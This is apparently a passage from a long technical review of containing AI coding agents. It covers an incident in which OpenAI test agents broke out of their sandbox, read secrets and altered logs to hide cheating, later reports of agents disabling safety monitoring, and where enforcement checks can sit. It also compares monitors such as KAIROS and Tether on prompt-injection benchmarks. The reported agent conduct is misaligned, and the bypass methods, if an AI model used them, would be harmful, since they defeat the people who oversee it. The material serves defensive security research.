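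The first result is encouraging, but a much lower rate may not be enough when so many agents work at once. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another. If just one had found a way out, it could have shared the method with the rest.

OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved their ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, which gives them an advantage in this case. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the run continue.

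These monitors only read the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI could have run them without affecting the test, whereas classifiers that block hacking would have spoiled it. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on other uses, such as internal coding agents.

Some agents tried to erase or alter the logs of their actions to hide their cheating from the scoring program. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. Investigators could later reconstruct much of what the agents had done.

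### OpenAI's response

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It required every workload in the affected research environment to use a microVM and at first denied all outbound network access. It cut off the mirror and later removed it from the environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack.

These measures went further than the repairs of 5 and 6 July. Removing the mirror, which had undermined both barriers, also removed any flaws in it that nobody had found yet. The measures also slowed research, as OpenAI acknowledged at the time.

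OpenAI's main security lesson is that each objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, and no single control should be assumed reliable. In its new design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over its sandbox, the machine the sandbox runs on or a supporting service. High-risk workloads run in virtual machines behind two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Further restrictions are meant to stop a compromised workload or service from changing its own network boundary.

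OpenAI now also requires responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a similar rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, and responders had known which runs to stop, they could have stopped them about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop such runs quickly, and wants to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

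OpenAI will also use its own models to search its research environment for weaknesses. OpenAI had tested the original sandbox too, but the agents still found unknown flaws in the mirror.

The mirror's replacement is the hardest part of the design to judge. High-risk workloads may still use a service that provides cached internet content when a task needs it. Like the mirror, this service will accept requests from agents and handle material from outside. OpenAI says it is isolating or restricting such services. The two network layers will be independent only if a flaw in one of these services cannot let an agent past both.

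Experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) suggest that tests of the most capable models may need an environment with no connection to outside networks. Researchers would have to copy in every package before a test began, and the agent would have to do without any others. That would seriously restrict everyday coding work, but it seems acceptable for a test of how well a model can break into computers.

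## Where can enforcement sit outside the process, and what must hold for it to work?

In out-of-process enforcement, developers move a safety check out of the agent process so that code inside the process can no longer rewrite it. By itself, this meets only one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, that it be tamper-proof. Hostile code must also be unable to act without going through the check. The check may have less information the farther it is from the agent. Close to the agent, it can examine a tool's name and arguments, but farther away it may have only a network address or a valid password to go on.

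### One check in four positions

The example company's guardrail allows connections only to approved hosts, including its repository host and its cloud provider. Suppose the harness loads a poisoned package that tries to send the cloud key to an attacker's server. If the guardrail's check is inside the agent process, the package bypasses it by opening its own connection.

The developers then move the check into a second process under the same user account, and the harness consults it before each tool call. The package can no longer rewrite the check in memory, but it can still send out the key as easily as before by opening its own connection, which bypasses the check. It may also be able to edit the list of approved hosts or stop the checking process, since both processes have the same rights over the user's files and programs.

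Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes an early OpenAI prototype that ran the agent's commands under the developer's own account. Windows enforced the limits on where those commands could write files, but the network limits were only settings that directed common tools to a dead address. Wiesen calls them "only advisory" because a program could ignore them. Windows Firewall could have enforced a real block, but its rules could not separate the agent's commands from the developer's other programs while both ran as the same user. OpenAI therefore created two extra accounts for the commands, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. As a result, setting up the sandbox now requires administrator rights.

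In the third position, the agent process runs under its own account and the check runs under another, or the agent runs in a virtual machine and the check runs on the host machine. A firewall drops any connection that does not go through the check. The package can't edit the list, stop the check or reach the attacker's server directly. It can still read the cloud key and use it with the cloud provider, which is on the list of approved hosts.

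Finally, the company moves the check to a gateway on another machine and stores the cloud key and repository token there. The harness sends its requests to the gateway, which adds the right credential to those it allows. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a proxy (a server that forwards requests for another program) for its web-based coding agent. The proxy checks that the agent is pushing code only to the configured branch, then attaches the token and sends the request to GitHub.

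The package now finds no key to steal, but it can still ask the gateway for anything the agent is allowed to do. It can also send the source code on the agent's machine to a stranger, because that requires no credential. To block that transfer, the company still needs the firewall on the agent's machine or its host.

### What each placement can check

| Placement | What it can check | What it misses | What an attacker must control to defeat it |
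|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy process | Tool calls and their arguments | Anything the agent process does without a tool call | The user account it shares with the agent, or a direct route to files or the network |
| Operating-system kernel | Files, system calls and network addresses | The purpose of an action and the content of encrypted traffic | The kernel, or the program that sets its rules |
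| Host of a virtual machine | Traffic and shared files that cross the guest's boundary | Most of what happens inside the guest | The hypervisor, the host, or a service the host exposes to the guest |
| Network or tool gateway | Requests sent through it, and the responses | Requests that take another route | The gateway, its settings, or a route around it |
| Remote service | The credential and the request | The task that the user gave the agent | The service, or a credential with wider rights |

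OpenParallax's *Structural Isolation* describes a system in which the agent process talks to the model and proposes tool calls to a separate engine process, which evaluates them and carries them out. OpenParallax says that even a fully compromised agent can only send proposals, because its process contains no shell and no tool for writing files. But hostile code can open files without such a tool, so the claim depends on the kernel sandbox around the agent process, which OpenParallax calls best-effort. On Windows the sandbox restricts neither file nor network access, on Linux its network limits require kernel 6.7 or later, and on an unsupported system the agent starts without it and logs that the sandbox is missing.

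The process that carries out an action should also avoid relying on another component's approval. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tests a chain of agents in which a compromised validator forges approvals. In some trials the validator also holds the signing key, so its forgeries carry valid signatures. The executor, which makes the real tool calls, verifies the signature and then checks the action against its own policy, so a valid signature is not enough to get a forbidden action through. In most of the experiments the executor's policy already matched the correct answer for each task, so those experiments test whether the executor enforces its policy, not whether it can recognise a danger that the policy's author missed.

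Kernel rules apply to a script as they do to any other program, so they cover actions within scripts that a check on tool calls can miss. They are weaker when another program acts on the agent's behalf. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that follows individual system calls, but even this monitor cannot trace in detail what a database or background service does for the agent.

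A check on a virtual machine's host can keep enforcing its rules even if an attacker takes control of the guest's kernel, but from outside the guest it is hard to tell which program sent a request. A helper inside the guest can report this, though an attacker who controls the guest's kernel could presumably falsify the report. Network checks can also run on separate hardware. NVIDIA promotes its BlueField data processing units, which are separate processors that handle a server's network traffic, as a place to enforce security rules for AI workloads.

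How much a network gateway can check depends on whether it decrypts the traffic. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described a proxy for Claude Code that ran outside the sandbox and judged each connection by the hostname the program supplied, without decrypting the traffic. Anthropic warned that code in the sandbox might disguise its real destination, and that approving a broad domain such as github.com could let data out. Companies that need stronger checks can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects requests. That proxy needs careful protection because it can read everything the agent sends, including passwords.

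A tool gateway has more information because it translates each request into an operation on a particular record. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each call before it reaches the service and filters the response before the model receives it. The data owner sets the maximum that any agent may do, and a second policy can only narrow this for a particular agent. The gateway holds the credential for the service, and it refuses the call if it cannot establish the agent's identity or evaluate a policy.

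Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version with four models and simulated copies of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure when protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, from a set of 3,621 trials, the failure rate fell from 57.6 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent, partly because some of the earlier successes had involved such a failure. The share of tasks completed usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points.

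These results are strong evidence that a gateway can restrain a misled or careless model. They do not cover poisoned dependencies, because the threat model excludes supply-chain attacks and assumes the attacker has no path around the gateway. Filtering also did not stop every leak. In four answers, a model reconstructed a protected value it had never received, and in another trial the number of records returned revealed information.

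The service that receives a request has complete control over its own data, but it can usually check the request only against what the credential allows. Millstone and colleagues give the example of an agent that is meant to summarise one project's issues but holds a credential that covers many projects. The service will accept a request to read any of them. A narrower credential solves this only if whoever issues it knows what the task is.

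The model provider also runs a remote service, which can examine the agent's conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the company's monitoring runs asynchronously, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern. The monitor can end the session to limit further harm, but it cannot block the action in advance or undo it. A poisoned package that never calls the model would leave no trace in the conversation.

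### No path around the check

CrowdStrike, a security company that uses agents for hacking research, has separate checks for shell commands and for tool calls. It acknowledges in *Secure Agent Harness Execution* that neither check backs up the other, and that a kind of action nobody anticipated would bypass both. The company relies on limits, such as kernel rules and a firewall, that apply whatever form an action takes.

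Denying all access and then opening a single route is easier than finding and closing each unwanted route, which OpenAI's first Windows prototype tried to do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends the stricter approach of running the model in a process that has no network credentials and having software outside the model enforce lists of permitted operations and destinations.

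### Settings the agent cannot write

An agent can undermine a check in another process, or even on another machine, if it can change the files that control that check. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a sandbox runtime that encloses all of Claude Code. Claude Code needs write access to the folders that hold its own configuration, so a sandboxed session could leave settings there for the next, unsandboxed launch. Anthropic therefore tells users to deny writes to the specific files Claude Code loads its settings from, and to install the runtime outside every folder the agent can write to.

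This condition matters even without an attacker. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases of agents weakening the company's safety monitoring while doing routine work. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends making the core policy impossible for the agent to change.

The rules still need to be updatable when the agent's work changes. The agent can propose an addition, such as a new host, as long as a person or a separate program decides whether to accept it. People who approve many similar requests stop reading them carefully, so frequent requests make their decisions less reliable.

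### Denial when the check fails

If a check crashes, loses its connection or fails to load its rules, the safe response is to block the action. In May 2026, if Claude Code's sandbox could not start, it showed a warning and ran commands without one by default, though a company could choose a setting that made the failed start a fatal error. Anthropic's newer sandbox runtime refuses to start if its settings file is empty or invalid. If there is no settings file, it starts with the network blocked and allows writes to only a few folders, so a successful start does not prove that it has loaded the user's rules.

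Requests for human approval should also be denied by default. At CrowdStrike, an operator's failure to respond counts as a refusal. Denial by default does let an attacker easily stop the agent's work by crashing the check. A stopped agent is usually better than an unrestricted one, but it is a real problem for a company whose agents run a customer service desk, and the company will be most tempted to choose the permissive setting during an outage.

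### Credentials on the far side

Keeping credentials outside the boundary prevents hostile code from copying them and using them later from another machine. It also makes the check harder to bypass. A package that finds an unguarded route to the repository host still cannot change a private repository without a token, so it has to go through the gateway.

The gateway that adds the credential must check the destination of every request, as the flaw in Docker Sandboxes showed, and must also check what the request does. If it attaches the repository token to any request for the right host, a poisoned package can use the token without ever holding it. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the gateway in the role of Hardy's compiler.

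### Coverage of whatever the agent starts

Programs that an agent starts inside a sandbox normally inherit its rules, and Wiesen describes the same for Codex commands on Windows. But the rules do not apply to processes that start outside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and their descendants, while MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run unrestricted on the host. In the Windows version of Codex, the harness runs as the ordinary user. In both products, a poisoned package that the harness loads runs outside the sandbox.

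Coverage can also become incomplete during a session. On Linux, Anthropic's runtime decides at launch which sensitive files to protect, so it does not cover repositories that the agent creates later. Rules on the agent's machine do not apply to other machines either. If the example agent uses its cloud key to start a server, only the cloud provider's limits, or a gateway that handles the request, can restrict what the new server does.

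### CrowdStrike's ward

In ward, CrowdStrike's sandbox for agents, an unsandboxed supervisor process applies the kernel's Landlock or Seatbelt rules before any of the agent's code runs, then starts the agent as a child process. According to CrowdStrike, neither the agent nor the harness can widen the permissions afterwards. All network traffic goes through a proxy in the supervisor, which checks each destination against a list of approved domains and adds credentials to requests. The supervisor also keeps a log that the agent cannot modify. If the configuration fails to load, the launch stops.

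As described, this satisfies most of the conditions. CrowdStrike says ward cannot withstand an attack on the kernel, and the company never uses it alone. ward is one of seven layers, including a virtual machine, containers, a firewall that blocks traffic by default, and limits on spending and running time.

One of the other layers may be outside the model but inside the process. CrowdStrike says the agent cannot modify or route around the hook that examines each shell command, but it also calls this a "harness-level hook". Hostile code in the harness might never trigger the hook, and the company would then depend on ward and the layers around it.

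CrowdStrike reports that none of its attacking agents has escaped yet. It does not say how many tests it ran, and it notes that some layers may be inactive in a given experiment. The result is encouraging, but CrowdStrike designed the system itself, and the result is hard to compare with anyone else's.

### NVIDIA's OpenShell

In March 2026, NVIDIA announced OpenShell, an open-source program for running agents (Ashley, 2026, *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*). At the launch, NVIDIA criticised agents whose guardrails run in the process they guard, and said of OpenShell's limits that "the agent cannot override them, even if compromised".

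The check has since moved out of the sandbox. In May, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described a supervisor that ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. By November, NVIDIA's *Architecture* described a supervisor that runs in its own container with Docker, or as a process on the host with a virtual machine. A smaller component stays beside the agent. It reports what the agent is trying to do, but makes no policy decisions and holds no credentials worth stealing.

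When the agent tries to open a connection, this component identifies the program responsible and passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor compares it with the policy, adds any credential the policy allows, opens the real connection and relays the traffic. The agent's side has no other way to reach the network. In the virtual machine version, for example, the guest has no network device. If the link to the supervisor drops, the agent freezes, and OpenShell shuts it down unless the link recovers in time.

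The new layout is stronger because an attacker who takes over the sandbox must still cross a boundary to reach the supervisor. The strength of that boundary depends on the installation. Two Docker containers on one machine still share a kernel. On Kubernetes, the operator must supply networking software that enforces the rule against other connections. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that the outer barrier is missing without that software.

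Some defaults are also weaker than the launch claim suggests. OpenShell denies connections to unlisted hosts by default. But its rules on individual requests, such as one that lets an agent read records but not delete them, start in "audit" mode, in which the supervisor logs a violation and forwards the request anyway. NVIDIA recommends this mode for testing the rules and tells users to switch to enforcement afterwards. If a company forgets to switch, these rules won't block forbidden requests.

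On 25 August NVIDIA published several flaws in OpenShell. The most serious, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, could let an attacker escape the sandbox, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), an entry in the Croatian national computer emergency team's database. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) describes a way to bypass the rules on individual web requests. The launch claim was therefore too strong for those versions.

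A third flaw involved OpenShell's gateway, a central service that manages many sandboxes and delivers their policies. A malicious gateway could run commands on a system connected to it, according to *CVE-2026-65091* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities. Moving enforcement outside the agent's process protects it from the agent but creates a central component worth attacking. In *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told administrators to apply the available updates.

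### Why independence matters

Any of these controls can fail, so designers use several. The extra ones help less if they fail for the same reasons.

Take two controls that each fail to stop an attack 10 per cent of the time. The figures here are illustrative, not measurements of any product. If the failures are independent, both controls fail together in 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 per cent of attacks. Now suppose that in 5 per cent of attacks a shared cause, such as a kernel flaw, defeats both at once, and that in the other 95 per cent each still fails 10 per cent of the time for its own reasons. The chance that both fail is then

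0.05 + (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.0595,

or about 6 per cent, which is six times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

Adding a third control of the same kind would reduce the figure only to about 5.1 per cent, because the shared cause would defeat that control too. Removing the shared cause and keeping the original two controls would reduce it to 1 per cent. Real attacks don't fit this calculation as neatly, because a persistent agent can make thousands of attempts and share what it learns. This makes a shared weakness more dangerous, since the agent needs to find it only once.

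CrowdStrike describes its layers as independent mechanisms that fail independently. This is plausible for some pairs, since a flaw in the shell command filter should not affect a firewall on another machine. But ward and the containers both depend on the kernel of the virtual machine they run in, so a single kernel flaw could defeat both. CrowdStrike answers that the virtual machine and the network controls would remain. That is a good reason to have them, but it still means there are fewer separate obstacles than layers.

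Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) argues that each layer should have its own trust boundary, and suggests companies ask which controls would keep working if the agent's runtime were compromised. Traefik sells three gateways for this purpose, covering ordinary network requests, model traffic and tool calls. All three would keep working if a package in the agent process were poisoned. But if they run the same software under the same administrator account, a flaw in that software or a stolen password could disable them all.

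When separate controls fail together, the shared cause is often administrative. The example company might put its firewall on the virtual machine's host and its credentials in a gateway on another server. If both are in the company's cloud account, and the cloud key can change firewall rules and server settings, anyone who can use that key freely can switch off both.

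## How well does a monitor at the sandbox boundary perform in tests?

A monitor at a sandbox's boundary can check an agent's effects on the outside world, including those that a script or poisoned package causes without a tool call. KAIROS, which Hempel and colleagues published in October 2026, is one of the most thoroughly tested examples. It runs an unmodified coding agent in a microVM, and a monitor on the host checks each file change and network request.

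### Confinement and authorisation

Hempel and colleagues divide the monitor's job into confinement and authorisation. Confinement means that the agent's effects can leave the virtual machine only through the monitor, and only once the monitor releases them. Authorisation means choosing which effects to release. An effect is any action that someone outside could observe, such as a change to the user's project or a network request.

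KAIROS's confinement consists of three guarantees:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees hold however the agent behaves and however bad the monitor's decisions are, so they cover a poisoned package as well as a misled model. They depend on the agent having no other channel to the outside, and on the host and the monitor working correctly. KAIROS also depends on the model's provider not cooperating with the attacker, because KAIROS decrypts and logs traffic to the provider but always lets it through.

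Confinement alone does not prevent harm within the area the agent may use, because a rule that lets a program write to a folder also lets it destroy the files there. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) tests this with 65 commands, 25 of which caused harm on an unprotected machine. Of those 25, 8 still caused harm under a profile for AppArmor, the Linux access-control tool.

### Release, refuse or defer

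KAIROS authorises effects using a policy that the operator writes in advance. The policy lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. If an explicit rule forbids an effect, the monitor refuses it. Otherwise, it checks whether the values that control the effect, such as a destination or a command, came from a trusted source, and whether the destination may receive the data. It releases an effect that passes both checks and defers one that fails either. For example, it releases a request that carries public data to an address given in the user's task, but defers the same request if the address came from an email.

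Deferring an effect means holding it while the agent continues. A deferred file change goes into a copy of the project that only the agent can use. A deferred request waits at the boundary, and the agent receives a stand-in reply. This doesn't work when the agent needs the real reply, such as when it fetches a web page, so someone has to approve or block those requests before they leave the sandbox.

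A person or program, which Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, makes the decision. In their tests, the oracle was a language model that received the user's task, the history of effects and the origin of each value. It can release or refuse only effects the policy deferred, and it cannot overturn a refusal. If the oracle fails or returns an unreadable answer, KAIROS refuses the effect.

### A file written on a stranger's instruction

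Hempel and colleagues illustrate deferral with a user, Alice, whose agent is setting up a repository. The agent reads a guide in which a stranger, Eve, tells it to add a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before it records a change. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, so a monitor would disrupt ordinary work if it refused them all, but letting this one through would leave a hostile script in Alice's project.

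The policy cannot trace the hook to a trusted source, so KAIROS defers the write and puts the hook in the agent's copy of the project. When the agent commits its work, the hook runs and tries to send Alice's private key to an outside address, but the policy blocks the attempt. Based on this evidence, the oracle discards the hook, which never reached Alice's real project.

Holding the write also keeps the file away from programs on the host, such as the code editors in the sandbox escapes that Pillar reported. But waiting helps only if the file does something revealing before KAIROS has to decide. KAIROS must decide by the end of the task, or sooner if it needs to hold another group of changes, because the prototype can hold only one group at a time.

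### Results against prompt injection

AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test FORGE, has 97 tasks in four simulated sets of applications, with 629 prompt injection cases. Hempel and colleagues compared KAIROS with five other defences, using GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
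| Marking untrusted text as data | 49.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| A classifier that detects injections | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

With KAIROS, few attacks succeeded and the agent completed a high share of its tasks. On tasks without an attack, its completion rate was 2.4 points higher than the undefended agent's. That difference is only a few tasks, and each configuration ran once, so it isn't evidence that the monitor improves the agent's work. The gain under attack is larger and easier to explain. An undefended agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task, whereas KAIROS sends the agent a message that the action was refused and the rest of the task still needs to be done.

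Hempel and colleagues also ran a strict version that refuses everything the policy would defer. About as many attacks succeeded as before, but when there was no attack, the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of its tasks. So the policy provides nearly all the protection, while deferral and the oracle allow useful work that the strict version would block. On tasks without an attack, the policy released 83 per cent of effects on its own, and the oracle wrongly refused one of the rest.

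Dongol (2026) proves in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a stricter monitor can make an agent safe from a defined class of injected leaks. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. A benchmark cannot provide such a guarantee because it tests only the attacks it includes. But under this rule, an agent that reads an email would lose the tool it needs to reply.

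KAIROS performed less well on AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to keep planning as it finds new information. With GPT-4o as the agent, 1.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, against 37.8 per cent with no defence. Without an attack, the agent completed 51.7 per cent of tasks, against 53.3 per cent undefended. Under attack, however, it completed only 37.1 per cent, against 55.5 per cent undefended. It completed fewer tasks because later steps depended on actions that KAIROS had held. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90 per cent of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 per cent. This loss could be a serious problem for agents that work for hours.

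A third benchmark, AutoDojo, uses a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds until it gets past the defence. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 8.8 per cent of these attacks succeeded against KAIROS and 52.4 per cent succeeded against an undefended agent. The attacks that got past KAIROS targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the attacker's text in that document as what the user wanted. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes this weakness in any monitor that is itself a model, which is "outside the agent but not outside the data". AutoDojo's attacker could observe only whether an attack had worked. An attacker who knew how the oracle worked might succeed more often, so the 8.8 per cent is a minimum.

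The monitoring itself added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per web request, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes. The oracle's own model calls add more overhead, increasing token use by 17.7 per cent on ordinary tasks and 33.6 per cent under attack.

### Progent and CaMeL

Progent and CaMeL work inside the agent framework, where they can use the name and arguments of each tool call. In Progent, a language model turns the user's task into rules about which calls the agent may make. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's task before the agent reads anything untrusted. A second, quarantined model handles the untrusted data, so the data cannot change the program's steps.

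CaMeL follows a fixed program, which explains both its near-perfect security on AgentDojo and its low completion rate. Hempel and colleagues left it out of the AgentDyn comparison because those tasks cannot be planned in advance. Progent let through 1.7 per cent of attacks on AgentDyn, the same as KAIROS, but its agent completed only 6.7 per cent of the tasks when not under attack. AutoDojo's adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.7 per cent of its attacks on Progent, a slightly lower rate than against KAIROS.

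The developers of Progent and CaMeL have reported better AgentDojo results than these. In tests by Progent's developers, the system reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026). CaMeL's developers reported that 77 per cent of tasks were completed, compared with 84 per cent without the defence. Different models and settings probably explain part of the gap. For example, Progent's developers used GPT-4o with an automatic-approval setting, whereas Hempel and colleagues allowed no approval of blocked actions. Researchers also tend to know their own system better than its rivals. KAIROS is clearly competitive, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

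Against a poisoned package, where a defence sits matters more than how it ranks in tests. Progent and CaMeL cover only the tools that the framework declares, so hostile code in the framework's process could bypass them. Hempel and colleagues regard framework and boundary defences as complementary.

### What the KAIROS benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so there was no virtual machine boundary to monitor. Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that presented each simulated tool call to KAIROS as an effect. For each tool, the policy also specified whether its action was reversible and which argument contained the destination. At a real boundary, the monitor would receive only file operations and web requests, which are harder to interpret. The attack results therefore test how KAIROS makes decisions when it has more information than it normally would. The speed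 measurements used the real file and network channels but involved no attacks.

All the attacks were prompt injections, and no hostile code ran in the agent process. Hempel and colleagues also assume that nothing escapes the virtual machine, but the PwnEscape flaw broke that assumption in October.

The KAIROS paper claims only confinement against a fully adversarial agent. KAIROS identifies trusted and sensitive data by comparing values, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing, so it can lose track of data that hostile code has altered. It would probably also let a poisoned package send harmful changes to the example company's own repository. The prototype keeps the agent's credentials inside the virtual machine, where such a package could read them, though it would still have to get them past the monitor.

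The agent models are also old. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are older. KAIROS performed similarly on AgentDojo with two open-weight models: 1.3 per cent of attacks succeeded with Qwen3.6-35B and 2.4 per cent with Llama-3.3-70B. But none of these agents was trying to defeat the monitor, whereas OpenAI's agents tried to get past their network controls in July 2026. A more capable agent might resist more injections but also be better at finding gaps in the boundary.

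### What an approved request carries

Singh and Srinivasa tested a simpler combination of controls with real containers and web requests. A guard checked the agent's proposed calls, a sandbox blocked its network access, and a program on the host sent the requests the guard approved. They measured harm by examining the files and the requests that arrived, without relying on the controls' own logs.

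In Singh and Srinivasa's tests, no attack caused harm with the sandbox alone, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in a pilot and 12 of 24 in a larger set. Letting the host program send approved requests made the legitimate uploads work again, but it also let secrets out, because the guard checked where a request was going and not what it contained.

They then added a check that blocked any request containing a complete line from a sensitive file. All the ordinary work still succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set got past the check by sending only part of a line. A stricter check, which allowed only one exact text, stopped both attacks in a separate 12-run test but also rejected text with harmless formatting differences. After the researchers made it tolerate those differences, it accepted the legitimate uploads and still blocked the attacks. These studies were small, the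 last with only four runs, and used one local model, but they show that a secret can get out through an intact boundary.

### Tether

Sistla and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind or Google, published Tether in November 2026. It addresses this problem by following data from file to file. Tether runs each command the agent proposes in a temporary copy of the file system, records the command's system calls and holds its web requests. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

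Suppose an agent is allowed to upload a public status report but not a company's inventory. Tether lets the agent upload the report. If the agent then copies the inventory into the report file, Tether marks that file as sensitive and blocks the next upload, even though the command is identical. When a program reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second as possibly containing information from the first, even if the program changed the information's form. Unlike KAIROS, Tether therefore does not need to recognise the data itself.

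This caution also causes false alarms. A search through a whole disk opens any secret files on it, and Tether may then block harmless actions. The policy is written in Lean, the proof language also used for Agenra. Sistla and colleagues proved that the policy maintains seven safety properties, such as never sending secret data to an outside host. The proofs assume that Tether has interpreted the system calls correctly.

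Tether was tested on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of realistic software and system administration work. In the attack runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task alongside its assigned one. Tether blocked all 344 attack runs within its scope. It wrongly blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs in MonitoringBenchHonest (2.3 per cent) and 69 of 1,372 in LinuxArena (5.0 per cent). Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to review commands, caught 91.6 per cent of the same attacks and blocked 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs. It missed attacks hidden in scripts.

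The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs that used databases or background processes, though they found that a stricter policy could block many of these. Other attacks, such as a malicious change to code the agent is allowed to edit, break no rule about files or networks. The researchers judge that 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena runs need a language model to examine their content.

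Two features of the test probably made it easier for Tether. The researchers refined their policy using runs from the benchmarks, so its rules may fit these tests better than new ones. The runs were also recordings, so an agent could not try something else after Tether blocked it. In a separate experiment, an agent could keep trying to get past the monitor. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts against an early version and in none after the researchers fixed the gaps it had found. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only ten tasks in a simple test environment.

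The attackers in Tether's tests control the agent's commands, which is closer to compromising the agent process than planting text in an email is. However, Tether as described checks only the commands the agent proposes. A poisoned package in the harness could act without proposing a command, so Tether would need a second boundary around the harness to stop it.

### Tests with hostile code

Few tests place hostile code on the agent's side of the boundary. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that monitors an agent's system calls, and tests it on 50 runs of a benchmark in which an add-on can include a malicious script. The tool detected every successful case of data theft, destruction, denial of service and malware. But it only raises alerts, which may come too late to prevent a theft. The test was also limited because the script ran as a program the agent had started, not as part of the harness.

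*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) comes closer to testing a compromised agent process. Its tests run a hostile program inside the attacker's sandbox, with a second sandbox as the victim, and give every secret a unique value so thefts are easy to identify. Scripts carry out the attacks, so the tests measure enforcement directly and the results don't depend on whether a model obeys an injection. The tests also check what happens when a developer later uses files an attack left behind, for example by running an ordinary Git command outside the sandbox. They are still simpler than an attack through a poisoned dependency, which would run inside a harness that is also doing legitimate work with valid credentials.

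Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four agents, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input.

The design that assumes the most powerful attacker has not been tested against attacks. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker already controls the kernel of the agent's virtual machine and that the host may be helping the attacker. It puts OpenShell's supervisor in a second virtual machine and uses the processor's hardware and firmware to isolate the two machines from each other and from the host. The agent's files and network traffic must pass through the supervisor's machine, which also holds the real credentials.

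Abdollahi and colleagues measured only Airlock's speed in their evaluation, and they base their argument for its security on its design. Airlock raised the average time on 12 agent tasks from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or about 7 per cent. They ran these tests on a development board that imitates the necessary hardware, because no commercial processor had the required features. Their guarantees cover whether an action complies with the policy, but not whether a permitted action serves the user or an attacker.

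## How can the damage be limited once an agent process is lost?

Sandboxes and monitors restrict what hostile code can reach, but the code keeps whatever access the agent process needs for its work. A company can plan for this by assuming that an attacker controls the process and listing everything the attacker could use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts credentials as part of an agent's "blast radius". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, these include API keys, SSH keys, logged-in sessions, and OAuth grants, which let one program act for a user in another. The list should also cover the files the process can read and the network addresses it can contact. The company can then check whether the agent's current task needs each item.

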